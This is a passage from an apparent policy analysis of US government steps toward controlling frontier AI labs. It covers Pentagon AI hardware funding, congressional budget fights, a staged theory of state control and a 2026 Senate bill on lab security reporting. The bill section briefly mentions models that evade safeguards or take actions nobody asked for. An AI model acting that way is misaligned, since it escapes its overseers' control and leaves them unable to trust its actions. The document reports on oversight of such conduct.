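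Government ownership of this hardware would change the relationship with the labs but would not nationalize them. The Pentagon could run open models on its own machines without anyone's permission, and would depend less on the big cloud companies for hosting. It could also train models itself, since the request mentions a "strategic training core". The labs would still own their models and employ the people who know how to build better ones. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to pay for chips and power as part of a merged national project. The request resembles that spending on a much smaller scale, but it does not involve a merger.

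The same budget document includes $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in important technologies and take ownership stakes. Its examples include AI hardware but not model developers. An administration that wanted shares in a lab might still use such a fund to buy them.

Congress had not provided the money by late November. The Pentagon had put all $46 billion in a separate $350 billion package that depended on budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending bills by a simple majority. Leading Republican appropriators were already unenthusiastic about the idea in June. The House Appropriations Committee approved a $1.1 trillion defense bill by 34 votes to 27 and left the $350 billion to separate legislation, MeriTalk reported.

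The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the administration had moved core priorities into one-time funding, when suppliers need steady budgets. It also noted that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

The Senate bill moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Of that, $40.6 billion goes to new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion to the Golden Dome missile defense program and $5.7 billion to the F-35 fighter. The remaining $13 billion or so can't cover the full AI request.

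Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported on November 23 that the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. He expected total defense funding to be closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.45 trillion the administration wanted. Lawmakers could still fund part of the AI plan in a later bill. For now, the most expensive step toward state-owned AI is still a request, and members of the president's own party have been among those obstructing it.

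### Contracts as a stage on the way to harder control

The Cairo Review argues that soft nationalization has begun and expects it to go further. In its account, the government first learns what the labs are doing through model testing and reports on incidents and large computing clusters. Next it attaches conditions to training runs and risky deployments. Then it brings the labs into its own operations, with classified development, secure facilities and priority access to computing power. A takeover becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs.

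The government has not followed this sequence very closely. It put models on classified networks before it had a settled system for reviewing releases, and it threatened to use the Defense Production Act before the June order created the early-access arrangement. The stages are more useful as a list of things a government might do than as a timetable. The theory could also become impossible to disprove if every new rule counts as escalation and every quiet month only means that the next stage has yet to arrive.

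The theory's four possible triggers for tighter government control are easier to check. They are a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major development that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos was arguably an early case of a dangerous model, and the government responded by testing it and temporarily restricting its public version. The military also depended on Claude when the war with Iran began. The Pentagon demanded control over how Claude was used, as the theory predicts, but then replaced the supplier instead of seizing it.

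The government could replace a lab because other labs had comparable models and were willing to sell them. This is probably the most important condition in the argument, because replacement would no longer work if one lab gained a long lead or if all of them refused the same use. A direct takeover would still raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution. According to the Cairo Review, the likelier result is therefore something like today's defense industry, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and priority for the government in a crisis.

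A Senate bill from October 2026, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would move the labs somewhat toward state control. Proposed by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, it would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

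The companies would have to report on their security practices and on who has access to their model weights and training. They would also have to disclose sabotage, unauthorized access, and cases where a model evaded safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for. They would have to report a theft of model weights to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery, and a serious vulnerability within seven days of recognizing it as serious. Each company would certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete.

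The number of companies this would cover depends on whether a contract's "worth" means its ceiling or only the money obligated under it. A single 2025 prototype agreement is enough to bring in a lab if the ceiling counts, but the known payments under those agreements fall far short.

Supporters of the bill can fairly say that a buyer should know whether someone has stolen or tampered with the software it uses in war. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving toward deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks stressed the danger from adversaries and insiders. Weapons makers already accept close security supervision, so the proposal would not by itself make the labs unusual among defense suppliers.

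The reports would nevertheless cover much more than the Pentagon's own systems, because a lab often uses the same staff, training process and weights for its public and military models. Officials would learn about the whole company's security even though the Pentagon may provide only a tiny share of its revenue. The bill would not let them choose what the lab trains or how it sells to the public. A lab could also avoid the duties by giving up its large Pentagon deals. That would do the lab fairly little harm if the government treated it as the end of a contract, but much more if officials responded as they did to Anthropic.
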